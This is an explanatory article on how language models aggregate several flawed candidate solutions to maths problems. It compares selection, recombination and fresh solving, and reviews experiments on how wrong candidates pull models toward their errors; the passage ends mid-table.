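# Recovering a correct answer from flawed candidate solutions, and writing refinement prompts that do not copy errors

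## The task and the three ways a model can succeed at it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write their answers by sampling, so a model given the same question twice may produce solutions with different results. On hard problems, many of these solutions are wrong. A developer can use more computation to seek a better answer without retraining the model, by collecting several attempts, putting them in the prompt (the text the model receives) with the problem, and asking for an improved solution. Even wrong attempts may contain useful work, but they may also lead the model to repeat their mistakes.

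A short competition problem shows what this involves. Find the sum of the positive divisors of 9! that end in the digit 1. Since 9! = 362,880 = 2⁷ × 3⁴ × 5 × 7, and a number ending in 1 is neither even nor a multiple of 5, only threes and sevens can go into such a divisor. That leaves ten products to check (1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and each of these times 7), of which 1, 21 and 81 end in 1. The answer is 103. Now suppose that four attempts, invented here for illustration, came out like this:

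| Candidate | What the solution does | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factorises 9! correctly and rules out 2 and 5, then forgets the 7 and checks only powers of 3; finds 1 and 81 | 82 |
| 2 | Keeps both 3 and 7, but counts only three factors of 3 in 9!; finds 1 and 21 | 22 |
| 3 | Checks all ten products; finds 1, 21 and 81 | 103 |
| 4 | Lists the odd divisors by hand and skips 21; finds 1 and 81 | 82 |

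The model asked to improve on the four write-ups receives a prompt containing the problem, the write-ups, and an instruction. In the template from *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026), a header above each write-up gives its number and final answer. The instruction warns that some candidates may be wrong and asks the model to reuse correct reasoning and fix mistakes. The template from *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) allows for "any, all, or none" of the solutions being correct. Neither prompt marks candidate 3 as the right one, because in real use nobody knows which candidate is right.

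### Terms

Each of the four attempts is a *candidate*, an earlier attempt at the problem, right or wrong, that is included in the model's prompt. In *aggregation*, a model reads the problem and several candidates and writes a new answer in a single call. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) splits the procedure into candidate sampling, in which the model sees only the problem, and self-aggregation, in which it also sees the candidates. The same model can do both steps, or a second model can do the aggregation. In *self-refinement*, the only candidate is the model's own previous attempt. A *fresh solve* is a new attempt from the problem alone.

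*Majority vote* needs no further model call. A few lines of code count the final answers and return the most frequent one. In the example, this returns 82, which has two of the four votes but is wrong, even though the correct answer is among the candidates.

Two measures recur in this literature. *Pass@1* is the chance that one attempt is correct; *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) applies the second to programs, counting a problem as solved if any of k samples works, and warns against the obvious shortcut of computing it as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ from an estimated pass@1 of p, because that estimate is biased. The usual remedy is to draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and work out how often k samples taken from the pool would all be wrong:

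pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the four candidates above, with one correct, this gives 1/4 for pass@1 and 1 − 3/6 = 1/2 for pass@2, where the shortcut would give 0.44. As *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the measure also presupposes that every answer is plainly right or wrong. That suits a mathematics answer or a program with tests, and it is one reason why so much of the evidence comes from competition mathematics.

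Zhao and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 hard high-school problems with whole-number answers. A single attempt was right 35.7% of the time, a majority vote over eight attempts was right 45.9% of the time, and at least one of the eight was right 61.4% of the time. The vote therefore missed a correct answer that was present in roughly one case in six. No method that only picks among the eight attempts can do better than 61.4%, but a method that writes a new solution could, at least in principle.

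A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out long working, called its thinking, before it presents a solution. Commercial providers often hide this thinking, which may include several abandoned approaches that don't appear in the visible solution. Researchers therefore have to decide how much of the model's output to include in a candidate. Farmanfarmaian deleted any thinking text and cut each visible solution off at its first answer. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) had no access to the thinking of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so they asked the model to summarize its reasoning along with each answer. Results may differ depending on whether the candidates are cleaned-up solutions, summaries or full transcripts.

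### Selection, recombination and solving afresh

Suppose the model reads the four candidates and answers 103. It may have recognized that candidate 3 is correct and adopted its answer. This is *selection*, which works only if one of the candidates already has the right answer.

Without candidate 3, the remaining three form an *all-wrong set*, in which no candidate has the correct final answer. The model can still reach 103. Candidate 1 has the right number of threes and candidate 2 includes the seven, and together these give the ten products to check. Joining correct steps from candidates whose final answers are wrong is called *recombination*.

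The model may also have solved the problem from scratch, as it would on any other attempt, and got it right this time without using the candidates in the prompt.

The boundaries between these three ways are not sharp. Zhao and colleagues distinguish only two behaviours, selection and what they call synthesis, which includes finding mistakes and filling gaps as well as combining partial ideas. A model that takes candidate 1 and supplies the missing 7 from its own knowledge is doing something between recombination and a fresh solve. Such repairs are probably common.

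Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the routes, because an answer of 103 scores the same whichever one the model took. Farmanfarmaian argues that the ambiguity is clearest when every candidate is wrong. Selection must then fail, but the model could still reach a correct answer either by piecing together parts of the flawed candidates or by solving the problem from scratch. If it solves this problem from scratch a quarter of the time, about 25 of every 100 runs on all-wrong sets would end in 103 without any help from the candidates.

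The remedy is a control run in which the same model, with the same settings and output length limit, gets only the problem. The difference in accuracy between the two runs is the net effect of the prompt with candidates, including its length and instructions. This effect can be negative. Farmanfarmaian found that a small model did worse with candidates than without them when all the candidates were wrong. The difference also does not measure how often recombination happens. If the candidates lead the model to solve ten problems it would otherwise miss, and to miss ten it would otherwise solve, the difference is zero.

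Formatting problems can also make selection look like recovery from an all-wrong set. According to Farmanfarmaian, Qi and colleagues, who had earlier trained an aggregator, found that this explained most of their apparent recoveries. The scoring software had failed to extract a correct answer that was among the candidates, so the model had only selected it.

Reading the new solution helps somewhat. The divisor problem above comes from a real run, in which Venkatraman and colleagues gave four candidates to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, another small open model. The model answered 103, and its solution visibly borrowed from the candidates. The opening followed the wording of the first candidate. The factorisation used Legendre's formula, a rule for counting prime factors in a factorial, which only the second candidate had named. The observation that even numbers can be ruled out came from the fourth,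 which had left out the 7 for a while before noticing. The table of ten products was new. This is good evidence that the model reused steps, but weaker evidence that it needed them, since a model that can fill in such a table may well have managed the rest unaided.

A problem that the model can solve only by using the candidates has to be built on purpose. Farmanfarmaian constructed a task whose answer is the sum of two values, X + Y. One candidate supplied X and another supplied Y, but both gave wrong final answers. Aggregation got 76.7% of these problems right. Solving from scratch got none right, and neither did a version that showed only the candidates' final answers without their working. So even a small model can combine partial results when they are clean and only need adding. The experiment doesn't show how often it can do so with the messier partial solutions to real competition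 problems.

### Early history

Today's methods grew out of a dispute that began with older and much weaker models. In 2022 Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced majority voting over sampled solutions, which they called *self-consistency*, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. It works only where matching answers can be counted, and it ignores everything in a solution except the final answer.

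*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) instead worked with a single solution. The model wrote a draft, then feedback on the draft, then a revision, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks the outputs improved by about 20 percentage points on average, with large gains in dialogue and in making code readable. In mathematics the gain was only 0 to 0.2 points because the feedback step failed to catch errors. ChatGPT reviewed its own mathematics and found nothing wrong in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose above 5 points.

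*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that earlier reports of successful self-correction in reasoning had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so a right answer was never changed to a wrong one. With this stopping rule, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two.

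Such an outcome depends on the *fix rate*, the chance that a refinement step corrects a wrong answer, and the *break rate*, the chance that it spoils a right one. A model that starts at 95.5% has 4.5 wrong answers in a hundred to fix and 95.5 right ones to break, so a break rate of 5% would spoil more answers than a perfect fix rate could correct. Huang and colleagues also tested debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine responses each, debate reached 83.0% and plain voting 88.2%. These results concern models from 2023 and do not rule out gains where outside feedback exists, such as the output of a program the model has just written.

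In 2025, researchers turned to models that read many attempts at once. In *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) argued that ordinary training teaches a model to write solutions but hardly teaches it to judge them, so one should show it several solutions and ask for a new one instead of asking it to judge them. In their example, two of the three candidates gave the same wrong answer, but the model still wrote a correct solution, which was shorter than the correct candidate. The measured advantage was modest. With four model calls per method, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 30.3% on the MATH benchmark with Self-Refine, 31.7% with voting and 32.5% with aggregation. Zhao and colleagues then trained a model specifically to aggregate, and Venkatraman and colleagues repeated the aggregation step over many rounds.

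In March 2026, *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) called the approach a standard idea and likened it to Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy. For one problem of the physics olympiad, its agent wrote four solutions to each part, merged them in pairs, and then merged the two results. The paper's reason for merging is that it is easier to find the wrong one of two conflicting solutions than to tell whether a single solution is wrong. That seems right when the solutions conflict, but if both contain the same error, comparing them does not reveal it.

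The older difficulty persists in better models. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong attempts in the prompt still lower the accuracy of reasoning models and pull them toward similar errors, and it compares this to anchoring in people. The term goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used it for estimates that stay too close to a person's starting number. They spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 among people who had seen the wheel land on 10, and 45 among those who had seen it land on 65.

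## How often models recover when none, one or several candidates are right

Whether earlier attempts help a model depends largely on how many of them are right. Farmanfarmaian measured this by running the fresh-solve control separately on sets with no right candidates, exactly one, and two or more.

### With candidates and without

The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small open model from the divisor example, with no special training in aggregation. It first made 24 attempts at each of 60 competition problems, half from AIME 2025 and half from the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Farmanfarmaian then used the answer key to sort the attempts and build 472 sets of four. For each set, the model made three new attempts: one with the full candidates in the prompt, one with only their final answers, and one with the problem alone. All three had the same sampling settings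 and limit of 16,384 output tokens (word fragments). The comparison also included a majority vote over the four candidates' answers.

| Right candidates among the four | Sets | Full candidates | Final answers only | Fresh solve | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 15.5% | 18.6% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 128 | 67.2% | 53.9% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 124 | 88.7% | 71.0% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

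Fresh-solve accuracy rises from 27.7% to 59.7% down the table, even though a fresh solve uses no candidates, because harder problems produce more of the all-wrong sets. The fair comparison is therefore between figures in the same row. Comparing the 15.5% with the model's average accuracy would mix the effect of the candidates with the difficulty of the problems.

The model reached the right answer in 34 of 220 runs when the prompt included four wrong candidates, compared with 61 in the control, where it saw only the problem. The 34 correct answers therefore don't show that aggregation helped.

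Almost all of the loss came from problems the model could sometimes solve by itself. On 31 of the 55 problems in this group, at least one of the 24 original attempts had been right. The model was right in 57 of 124 runs on these problems when it started from scratch, but in only 28 of 124 when it was given candidates. Candidates made almost no difference on the other 24 problems, where every original attempt had failed and recombination would be most useful. There the model was right in 4 of 96 runs from scratch and 6 of 96 with candidates.

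Showing more wrong attempts did not help either. On the AIME problems, aggregation scored 17.0 points below a fresh solve with two wrong candidates, 13.0 below with four and 18.8 below with eight. If wrong attempts mostly supplied useful parts, we would expect the gap to shrink as more were shown.

When all the candidates were wrong, the model wrote an average of 1,737 tokens with them in the prompt and 8,310 without them, under the same token limit. When given candidates, the model seems mostly to judge and patch them, and it does much less solving of its own.

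When exactly one candidate was right, the order reversed. Aggregation reached 67.2%, a fresh solve 43.0% and voting 15.6%. Voting scored low because a single right answer among four can never win outright. If two of the wrong answers agree, they beat it, and if all four answers differ, the tie-breaking rule decides.

When two or more candidates are right, the same arithmetic favours voting. Voting can then fail only if two wrong answers agree and win the tie, or if the counting program treats two ways of writing the right answer as different, so its 96.0% is unsurprising. It also needs no further model call. Aggregation scored 88.7%, 29 points above a fresh solve, but it sometimes gave a wrong answer even though at least half of the candidates were right.

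### Which differences passed the test

Farmanfarmaian tested the differences from a fresh solve with a sign test. Within each group, the test counts the problems on which one method did better than the other, drops the ties, and calculates how often fair coin tosses would produce a split that lopsided. After adjustment for testing three groups, the probabilities were 0.024 for the all-wrong sets, 0.076 for sets with one right candidate and 0.013 for sets with two or more. The threshold was 0.025, so the loss with all-wrong sets passed narrowly and the gain with several right candidates also passed. The gain with one right candidate did not pass, although at 24 points it is twice the size of the all-wrong loss. The test does not account for the size of the differences, and only 32 problems contributed to that group.

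The threshold was stricter than the usual 0.05 because the data came in two stages. The AIME results alone gave a p-value of 0.109 for the all-wrong group. A rule fixed in advance called for a second set of problems if the value fell between 0.05 and 0.15, so Farmanfarmaian added HMMT. Testing twice raises the risk of a false positive, and the stricter threshold compensates for this, though Farmanfarmaian worked out the correction only after collecting the data. The all-wrong loss was similar in both contests, at 13.0 points on AIME and 11.6 on HMMT, which is reassuring. Still, the two methods differed on only about 20 of the 55 problems in that group, so the finding depends on a small sample.

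When two or more candidates are right, the difference between voting and aggregation is less certain. Voting did better on ten problems and aggregation on four, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 18% of the time.

Another limitation is that each candidate was cut off at its first answer, which removed any later correction. Almost all of the model's solutions (99.3%) had continued past that point, and about a fifth of them would have changed from right to wrong or the reverse if scored by their last answer. Some of the "wrong" candidates may therefore come from solutions that ended with the right answer. Farmanfarmaian checked the 178 all-wrong sets in which every solution was wrong by both its first and its last answer, and the loss was still 9.9 points. The model has not been tested with complete solutions.

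### Reading the working, or only the answers

When two or more candidates were right, the model scored 88.7% in the original results with the full solutions and 71.0% with only their final answers. Most or all of this difference came from the scoring.

The scoring program took the first answer it found in each response. This can score the wrong answer when a response quotes a candidate's answer before rejecting it, or states an intermediate value on the way to the solution. The original responses no longer existed, so Farmanfarmaian generated 1,416 new ones on the same sets and scored each twice, by its first answer and by its last.

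The main findings held when scoring used the last answer in each response instead of the first. On all-wrong sets, aggregation scored 15.9 points below a fresh solve, compared with 11.8 under first-answer scoring. With two or more candidates right, it scored 24.2 points above a fresh solve, compared with 29.0. But its advantage over the answers-only condition, which listed the candidates' answers without their reasoning, shrank from 16.1 points to 0.8. Farmanfarmaian read the responses by hand and found 24 in that condition that ended with the correct answer in a box, where the program had extracted an earlier number.

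This makes sense for sets with several right candidates, because if a list of four answers contains 103 twice, the repetition is a strong hint. With one right candidate there is often no such hint, so the working should matter more. The original gap for those sets was 13.3 points in favour of full solutions, but that figure still depends on first-answer scoring.

### Recombination is possible, but is it common?

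The working matters most clearly in the sum task described earlier, where only aggregation succeeded, 76.7% of the time. Farmanfarmaian built the task as a check on the experiment and decided beforehand that a gap of at least 30 points would count as a pass. If aggregation had failed here too, the poor result on all-wrong sets might have meant only that the prompt or the model could not support any recombination.

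The high score on the sum task is weak evidence of how often recombination happens in ordinary use. The task guarantees that the missing pieces are in the prompt and that they fit together. Four attempts at a competition problem may not meet either condition. They come from the same model and may all lack the same idea, which leaves nothing to combine. Even when one attempt contains the right step, the model has to recognise it among plausible wrong ones. On a real problem, the model can also ignore the candidates and solve it independently, which the sum task ruled out. On problems that had defeated all 24 attempts, the model succeeded in 6 of 96 runs with candidates, against 4 without them. This suggests that useful recombination was rare for this model, though it may have happened in some runs.

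### The same breakdown for a trained model

Training might change this. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Refine*, reported accuracy by number of right candidates for GSR-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that they had trained to aggregate. They took the sets as they came, without building them from an answer key, so their counts also show how often each case arises. On AIME 2024 the results were:

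| Right candidates among the four | Share of runs | Accuracy with candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 27% | 100% |
| Three | 16% | 97.4% |
| Two | 15% | 89.6% |
| One | 13% | 60.2% |
| None | 28% | 5.9% |

Accuracy rises by far the most when the number of correct candidates goes from none to one. The pattern also held on the other four mathematics benchmarks, where 49% to 66% of final answers were right when one candidate was right, and 3.4% to 9.0% when none was.

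Most of aggregation's advantage over voting comes from sets with exactly one right candidate, where the right answer was present but usually lost the vote. Over all 960 runs, aggregation was right 66.0% of the time and voting 60.0%, a difference of 58 runs. On sets with one right candidate, aggregation succeeded 77 times and voting about 24 times, based on its published rate of 18.8%, which gives aggregation a lead of 53. Sets with no right candidate add another 16 to that lead. To match the published totals, voting must have been ahead by 11 on sets with two or more right candidates, which is consistent with the direction of Farmanfarmaian's result.

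When all four candidates were wrong, the model still answered correctly in 16 of 272 runs (5.9%). Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that the model can do more than select a candidate, and it is, because there was no correct candidate to select. But the model might also solve some of these problems without seeing any candidates, and they did not measure how often it does. We therefore can't tell from the 5.9% whether the wrong candidates helped, had no effect or did harm.

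Their counts do allow a rough estimate of what a fresh solve would have achieved. Remove one candidate at random from each set and treat it as a fresh attempt. Let n₀ be the number of all-wrong cases and n₁ the number with one right. The three remaining candidates are all wrong in n₀ + n₁/4 cases, and in n₁/4 of these the removed attempt is right. The chance that a fresh attempt succeeds after three failures is then

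(n₁/4) / (n₀ + n₁/4)

For AIME 2024, with n₀ = 272 and n₁ = 128, this gives 32/304, or 10.5%. The chance of a correct answer should be somewhat lower after a fourth failure, because each failure makes it more likely that the problem is too hard for the model, so the right-hand column below is a rough upper bound for the missing control.

| Benchmark | Right after reading four wrong candidates | Fresh attempt right after three wrong ones (estimate) |
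|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| AMC 2022–23 | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| MATH500 | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 4.4% | 6.3% |

The same method shows how quickly the chance of solving a problem afresh falls with each failed attempt. On AIME 2024 it is 50.1% with no failures, then 24.8%, 15.6% and 10.5% after one, two and three. After four, it would probably be 7% or 8%, slightly above the 5.9% that the model achieved with candidates. On MATH500, recovery was further below the three-failure estimate, probably by more than a fourth failure would explain. Recovery exceeded the estimate only on the AMC problems, where it rests on 14 correct answers. By these estimates, solving afresh could account for nearly all the recoveries, but the samples are small and overlapping, so they cannot show that the candidates harmed GSR-7B.

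The same doubt applies to *PaCoRe* (2026), which describes another model trained to combine parallel attempts. It defines an "Emergent Correctness Rate" as the chance of a correct solution when every input is wrong, and tracks this rate during training to distinguish synthesis from simpler aggregation. But the rate will also rise if the model only gets better at solving problems from scratch.

Wang and colleagues also show one recovery in detail. The task is to find AB · AC in a triangle with circumradius 13, inradius 6 and AI perpendicular to IO, where I is the incentre and O the circumcentre. The four candidate answers, 384, 26√39, 312 and 26, were all wrong. The model found that 384 follows if the triangle has a right angle at A, then placed such a triangle on coordinates and showed that the two lines would not be perpendicular. Next it confirmed the second candidate's values of sin A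 and cos A, but noted that this candidate had made a mistake in finding the semiperimeter. It then used the angles B and C instead and reached the correct answer, 468.

The wrong candidates clearly shaped this solution. One gave the model a hypothesis to refute, and another gave it a partial result and a failed approach to avoid. But the model rederived the partial result from standard formulas, and the decisive last step came from none of the candidates. The example therefore falls between recombination and a fresh solve. It also can't show, as a single example, that the model would have failed without the candidates.

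### Larger and newer models

Farmanfarmaian also tested the reasoning version of the same small model, but it was right too often to provide much data on sets with few or no right candidates. Of its 240 sets, 200 contained at least two right candidates, and the sets with none came from only three problems. On those 200 sets, the model scored 96.0% when shown the candidates, 84.0% when solving from scratch and 98.0% by voting. Part of the 12-point gain from seeing candidates comes from the output limit, because 37 of the from-scratch attempts across all 240 sets ran out of tokens before giving an answer and counted as wrong.

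Cheng and colleagues tested commercial and open models on 60 AIME and HMMT problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They compared solving each problem from scratch with solving it after checking one wrong draft. With the wrong draft, average accuracy fell from 86.0% to 82.8% for GPT-5, from 95.8% to 94.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 51.1% to 17.7% for GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI. The direction agrees with Farmanfarmaian's result, but the loss is small for the strongest models, and for Gemini 3 Pro it may be noise. The drafts came from open models, so GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were checking the work of weaker solvers, which may be easier than finding their own mistakes.

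Cheng and colleagues also put one to four drafts in the prompt and varied the mix of right and wrong ones. Accuracy fell further as the number of wrong drafts grew, and right drafts usually brought large gains. But one right draft was not always enough. When wrong drafts outnumbered right ones, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-32B, two of the stronger open models, still struggled on graduate-level science questions and on a test of reasoning about code. The gain that Farmanfarmaian saw from a single right draft in mathematics may therefore not carry over to other subjects.

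A larger model can gain a lot of accuracy when the mixture of right and wrong solutions is favourable. In *Algorithmic Thinking Theory*, Bateni, Lattanzi and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five solutions at a time and varied how many were right. When they weighted each mixture by how often it would occur naturally, the final call beat the model's unaided accuracy by about 40%. However, they tested only two AIME 2025 questions, with 30 calls for each mixture, and chose questions that the model usually missed but sometimes solved, which leave the most room for selection. Accuracy declined when they kept one right solution and added up to twelve wrong ones.

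Their theory helps in reading such gains. In its main worked examples, an all-wrong set never leads to a right answer, so recombination and fresh solving play no part once candidates are in the prompt. Suppose that each candidate is right with probability x, independently of the others, and that a model given two candidates answers correctly with probability q if at least one of them is right. The new answer is then right with probability

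q(1 − (1 − x)²)

With x = 0.30 and q = 0.9, accuracy rises to 0.46 after one round of pairwise aggregation, 0.64 after two and 0.78 after three, then levels off at 2 − 1/q, or about 0.89. Selection alone can therefore raise accuracy steeply over several rounds, so gains like those Venkatraman and colleagues observed with repeated aggregation do not by themselves show that the model is combining partial solutions.

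Even strong models have difficulty finding the right candidate when there is only one. *ReThinker* (2026) breaks down the results of Gemini 3 Pro and openPangu-72B by how many of five candidates were right. When all five were right, both models always answered correctly. When only one was right, the success rate was 43.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, openPangu-72B missed the right candidate in all six such cases.

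On visual puzzles, too, the system rarely succeeded without a right candidate. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) collected up to 29 solutions per puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Three GPT-5.2 judges then read all of them together and could either pick an answer or compose a new one. At least one candidate was right for 144 of the 167 test grids, and the system solved 127 of these. It solved only one of the 23 grids with no right candidate, although the judges composed new answers 17 times in all. For that grid, different candidates had correctly worked out the layout of the rooms, the meaning of the arrows and the recolouring rule, and a judge combined them. This looks like recombination, but Land ran no control in which the judges solved the puzzles without seeing the candidates. With three judges working on each of the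 23 grids, it would not be very surprising if one judge had solved a grid independently.

For code, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared showing small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) their own failed program with having them try again from the problem alone. Showing the failed program worked best when the model first explained in words what had gone wrong. Even then, it scored 6.1 points below a fresh attempt for the smallest model and only matched it for the largest, while using 2.5 times as many output tokens.

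Recombination may be more useful for questions whose answers have many parts. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent for knowledge questions, many of them open-ended, where a good response can draw one fact from each of several attempts. On its PMBench test, the aggregator's response was better than all five attempts it read 23.7% of the time. If the agent had simply made a sixth attempt of the same average quality, that attempt would have been the best of the six at most 16.7% of the time. The aggregator exceeded this baseline by about 7 points, either because it combined the attempts or because it simply wrote better responses.

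## How a wrong candidate pulls the new answer toward it

Wrong candidates could lower accuracy in at least three ways. The model may copy an answer from the prompt. It may reject the answer but keep the approach behind it. Or it may work less well because the candidates add thousands of tokens to the prompt, largely regardless of their content. The best fix depends on the cause. Hiding the candidates' final answers would help against copying but not against an inherited approach, and a shorter prompt would help most if length is the problem.

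### The main experiment

The broadest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who coined the term *contextual drag*. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four mathematics contests (AIME and HMMT, 2024 and 2025), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), general-knowledge questions (MMLU-Redux), reasoning about code (CRUXEval-I) and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. They tested the three commercial models only on the contests because of the cost.

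For each task, the study used the three open models that did best and kept only the problems on which these models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. This left 10 to 21 problems of medium difficulty per contest and more than a hundred for each of the other tasks. The drafts were wrong attempts by the same three models, with the thinking removed. Each model tried every problem 16 times with no draft, 16 times with one and 16 times with two. Models given drafts were asked to check each one step by step, label it correct or incorrect, and then write their own solution, reusing any sound ideas.

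| Model | Task | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | HMMT 2025 | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-32B | MMLU-Redux | 67.2% | 32.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Game of 24 | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5 | AIME 2025 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | HMMT 2025 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
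| GPT-5 | HMMT 2024 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2024 | 21.9% | 22.3% | 27.0% |

In mathematics, one wrong draft in the prompt typically lowered the open models' accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and GPT-OSS-20B's by far more. The drops were often larger outside mathematics, and a second wrong draft usually made them larger still. Repeated sampling did not recover the lost accuracy. On HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-20B solved 53.0% of problems at least once in five attempts with a wrong draft in the prompt, compared with 58.6% in a single attempt without one.

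The last three rows of the table show no drop with one draft. Gemini 3 Pro made almost no errors on HMMT 2025 without a draft. Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained a little on HMMT 2024. Both do badly on these problems unaided, and the drafts came from stronger models, so even a wrong draft may have contained steps they would not have found.

The commercial models' losses were measured on few runs. AIME 2025 supplied 13 problems, so each percentage covers 208 attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro's drop from 94.2% to 90.4% is a difference of eight correct attempts. The published results give Gemini 2.5 Pro the same three figures on this contest, which looks like a copying error in one of the two rows.

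Part of GPT-OSS-20B's large drop in accuracy comes from the instruction to check the draft first. When Cheng and colleagues removed that instruction, the model's accuracy on HMMT 2025 rose from 20.5% to 42.3%, and its average loss over the four contests shrank from 33 points to 11. Nemotron-32B lost about 14 points with or without the instruction. The 33-point loss therefore overstates the effect of a wrong draft alone on GPT-OSS-20B, though that effect is still substantial.

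### Copying the answer

For the all-wrong sets, Farmanfarmaian measured the share of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers that matched one of the four candidates' answers. On AIME it was 84.5%. The model would have given some of these answers anyway, since the candidates are its own earlier attempts and it tends to repeat its mistakes. In the fresh-solve control, 37.1% of its wrong answers matched a candidate's. On HMMT the two figures were 89.2% and 50.6%.

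Together with the accuracies, these percentages give a breakdown of the 220 runs in each condition:

| Outcome | Four wrong candidates in the prompt | Fresh solve |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 34 | 61 |
| Wrong, and the same as a candidate's answer | 162 | 71 |
| Wrong in some other way | 24 | 88 |

With candidates in the prompt, 91 more runs ended on one of the candidates' answers, 27 fewer were right, and 64 fewer ended on other wrong answers. On balance, then, most of the copying replaced one wrong answer with another and did not reduce accuracy. This may be why Farmanfarmaian found no significant correlation across problems between the amount of matching and the loss in accuracy. The matching does not seem to be a scoring artefact. In the rerun scored by each response's last answer, the matching shares for both contests combined were 87.4% with candidates and 47.5% without.

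A model's output can match the displayed answer without being caused by it. To test for a causal effect, Farmanfarmaian moved each candidate's final answer out of the write-up into a separate line and varied only that line. The line showed the original wrong answer, a different wrong answer, or a note that the answer was masked. Showing a different wrong answer raised the chance that the model would output that answer by 6.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 11.8). The displayed answer therefore influences the model, but in this format it changed only a small share of the outputs.

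Masking the answer did not measurably change accuracy (−0.5 points, with an interval from −5.0 to +3.6). This is weaker evidence against copying than it looks, because on 53 of the 55 problems a masked answer also appeared earlier in the working, where the model could still read it.

The condition that showed only the candidates' answers better separates the effect of the answers from that of the working, and its prompt was short. In the rerun scored by last answers, showing four wrong answers lowered accuracy by 8.6 points compared with a fresh solve. Adding the working lowered it by another 7.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115). Neither figure is precise with 55 problems, but it appears that wrong answers can lower accuracy even without faulty reasoning attached.

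A bare wrong answer also misleads larger models. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 questions about the geometry of shapes, with a wrong numerical answer already in the conversation. Accuracy fell by 39% on average when the user suggested the wrong answer, and by 37% when it appeared as the model's own earlier reply.

They also gave seven small open models four-option questions from GPQA and inserted a randomly chosen wrong option into earlier turns. If the inserted option had no influence, it would match about a third of the models' wrong answers, because each question has three wrong options. After appearing in two earlier turns, it matched between 45% and 87% of them, and the share rose further with more repetitions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model in Farmanfarmaian's experiments, had the highest rate. A shared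 tendency to make the same mistake cannot explain these matches, since the inserted option did not come from the model.

A correct candidate can also pull the new answer toward it. Nam and colleagues put a correct program for a coding problem into five earlier turns and then asked for a solution 50 times. On three of the five problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program all 50 times, though it had earlier written 13, 3 and 27 different programs for those problems. Software agents can also copy actions. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small models that repeat a tool call right after it fails, and attributes this to the word-for-word record of the failed call in the prompt.

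### Keeping the approach

A model can avoid a draft's answer and still follow its reasoning. Lines of reasoning are hard to compare automatically, so Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four whole numbers into an expression that equals 24, using each number once. The answer is itself a small piece of reasoning, and it can be drawn as a tree with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the forks.

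Take the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and suppose that a wrong draft proposes (8 × 6) ÷ (4 + 2), which is 8. Its tree has a division at the top, with a multiplication of 8 and 6 on the left and an addition of 4 and 2 on the right. The *tree edit distance* between two such trees is the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, where a change inserts a node, deletes one or relabels one. These expressions, made up for illustration, show how it behaves:

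| New expression | Value | Distance from the draft |
|---|---|---|
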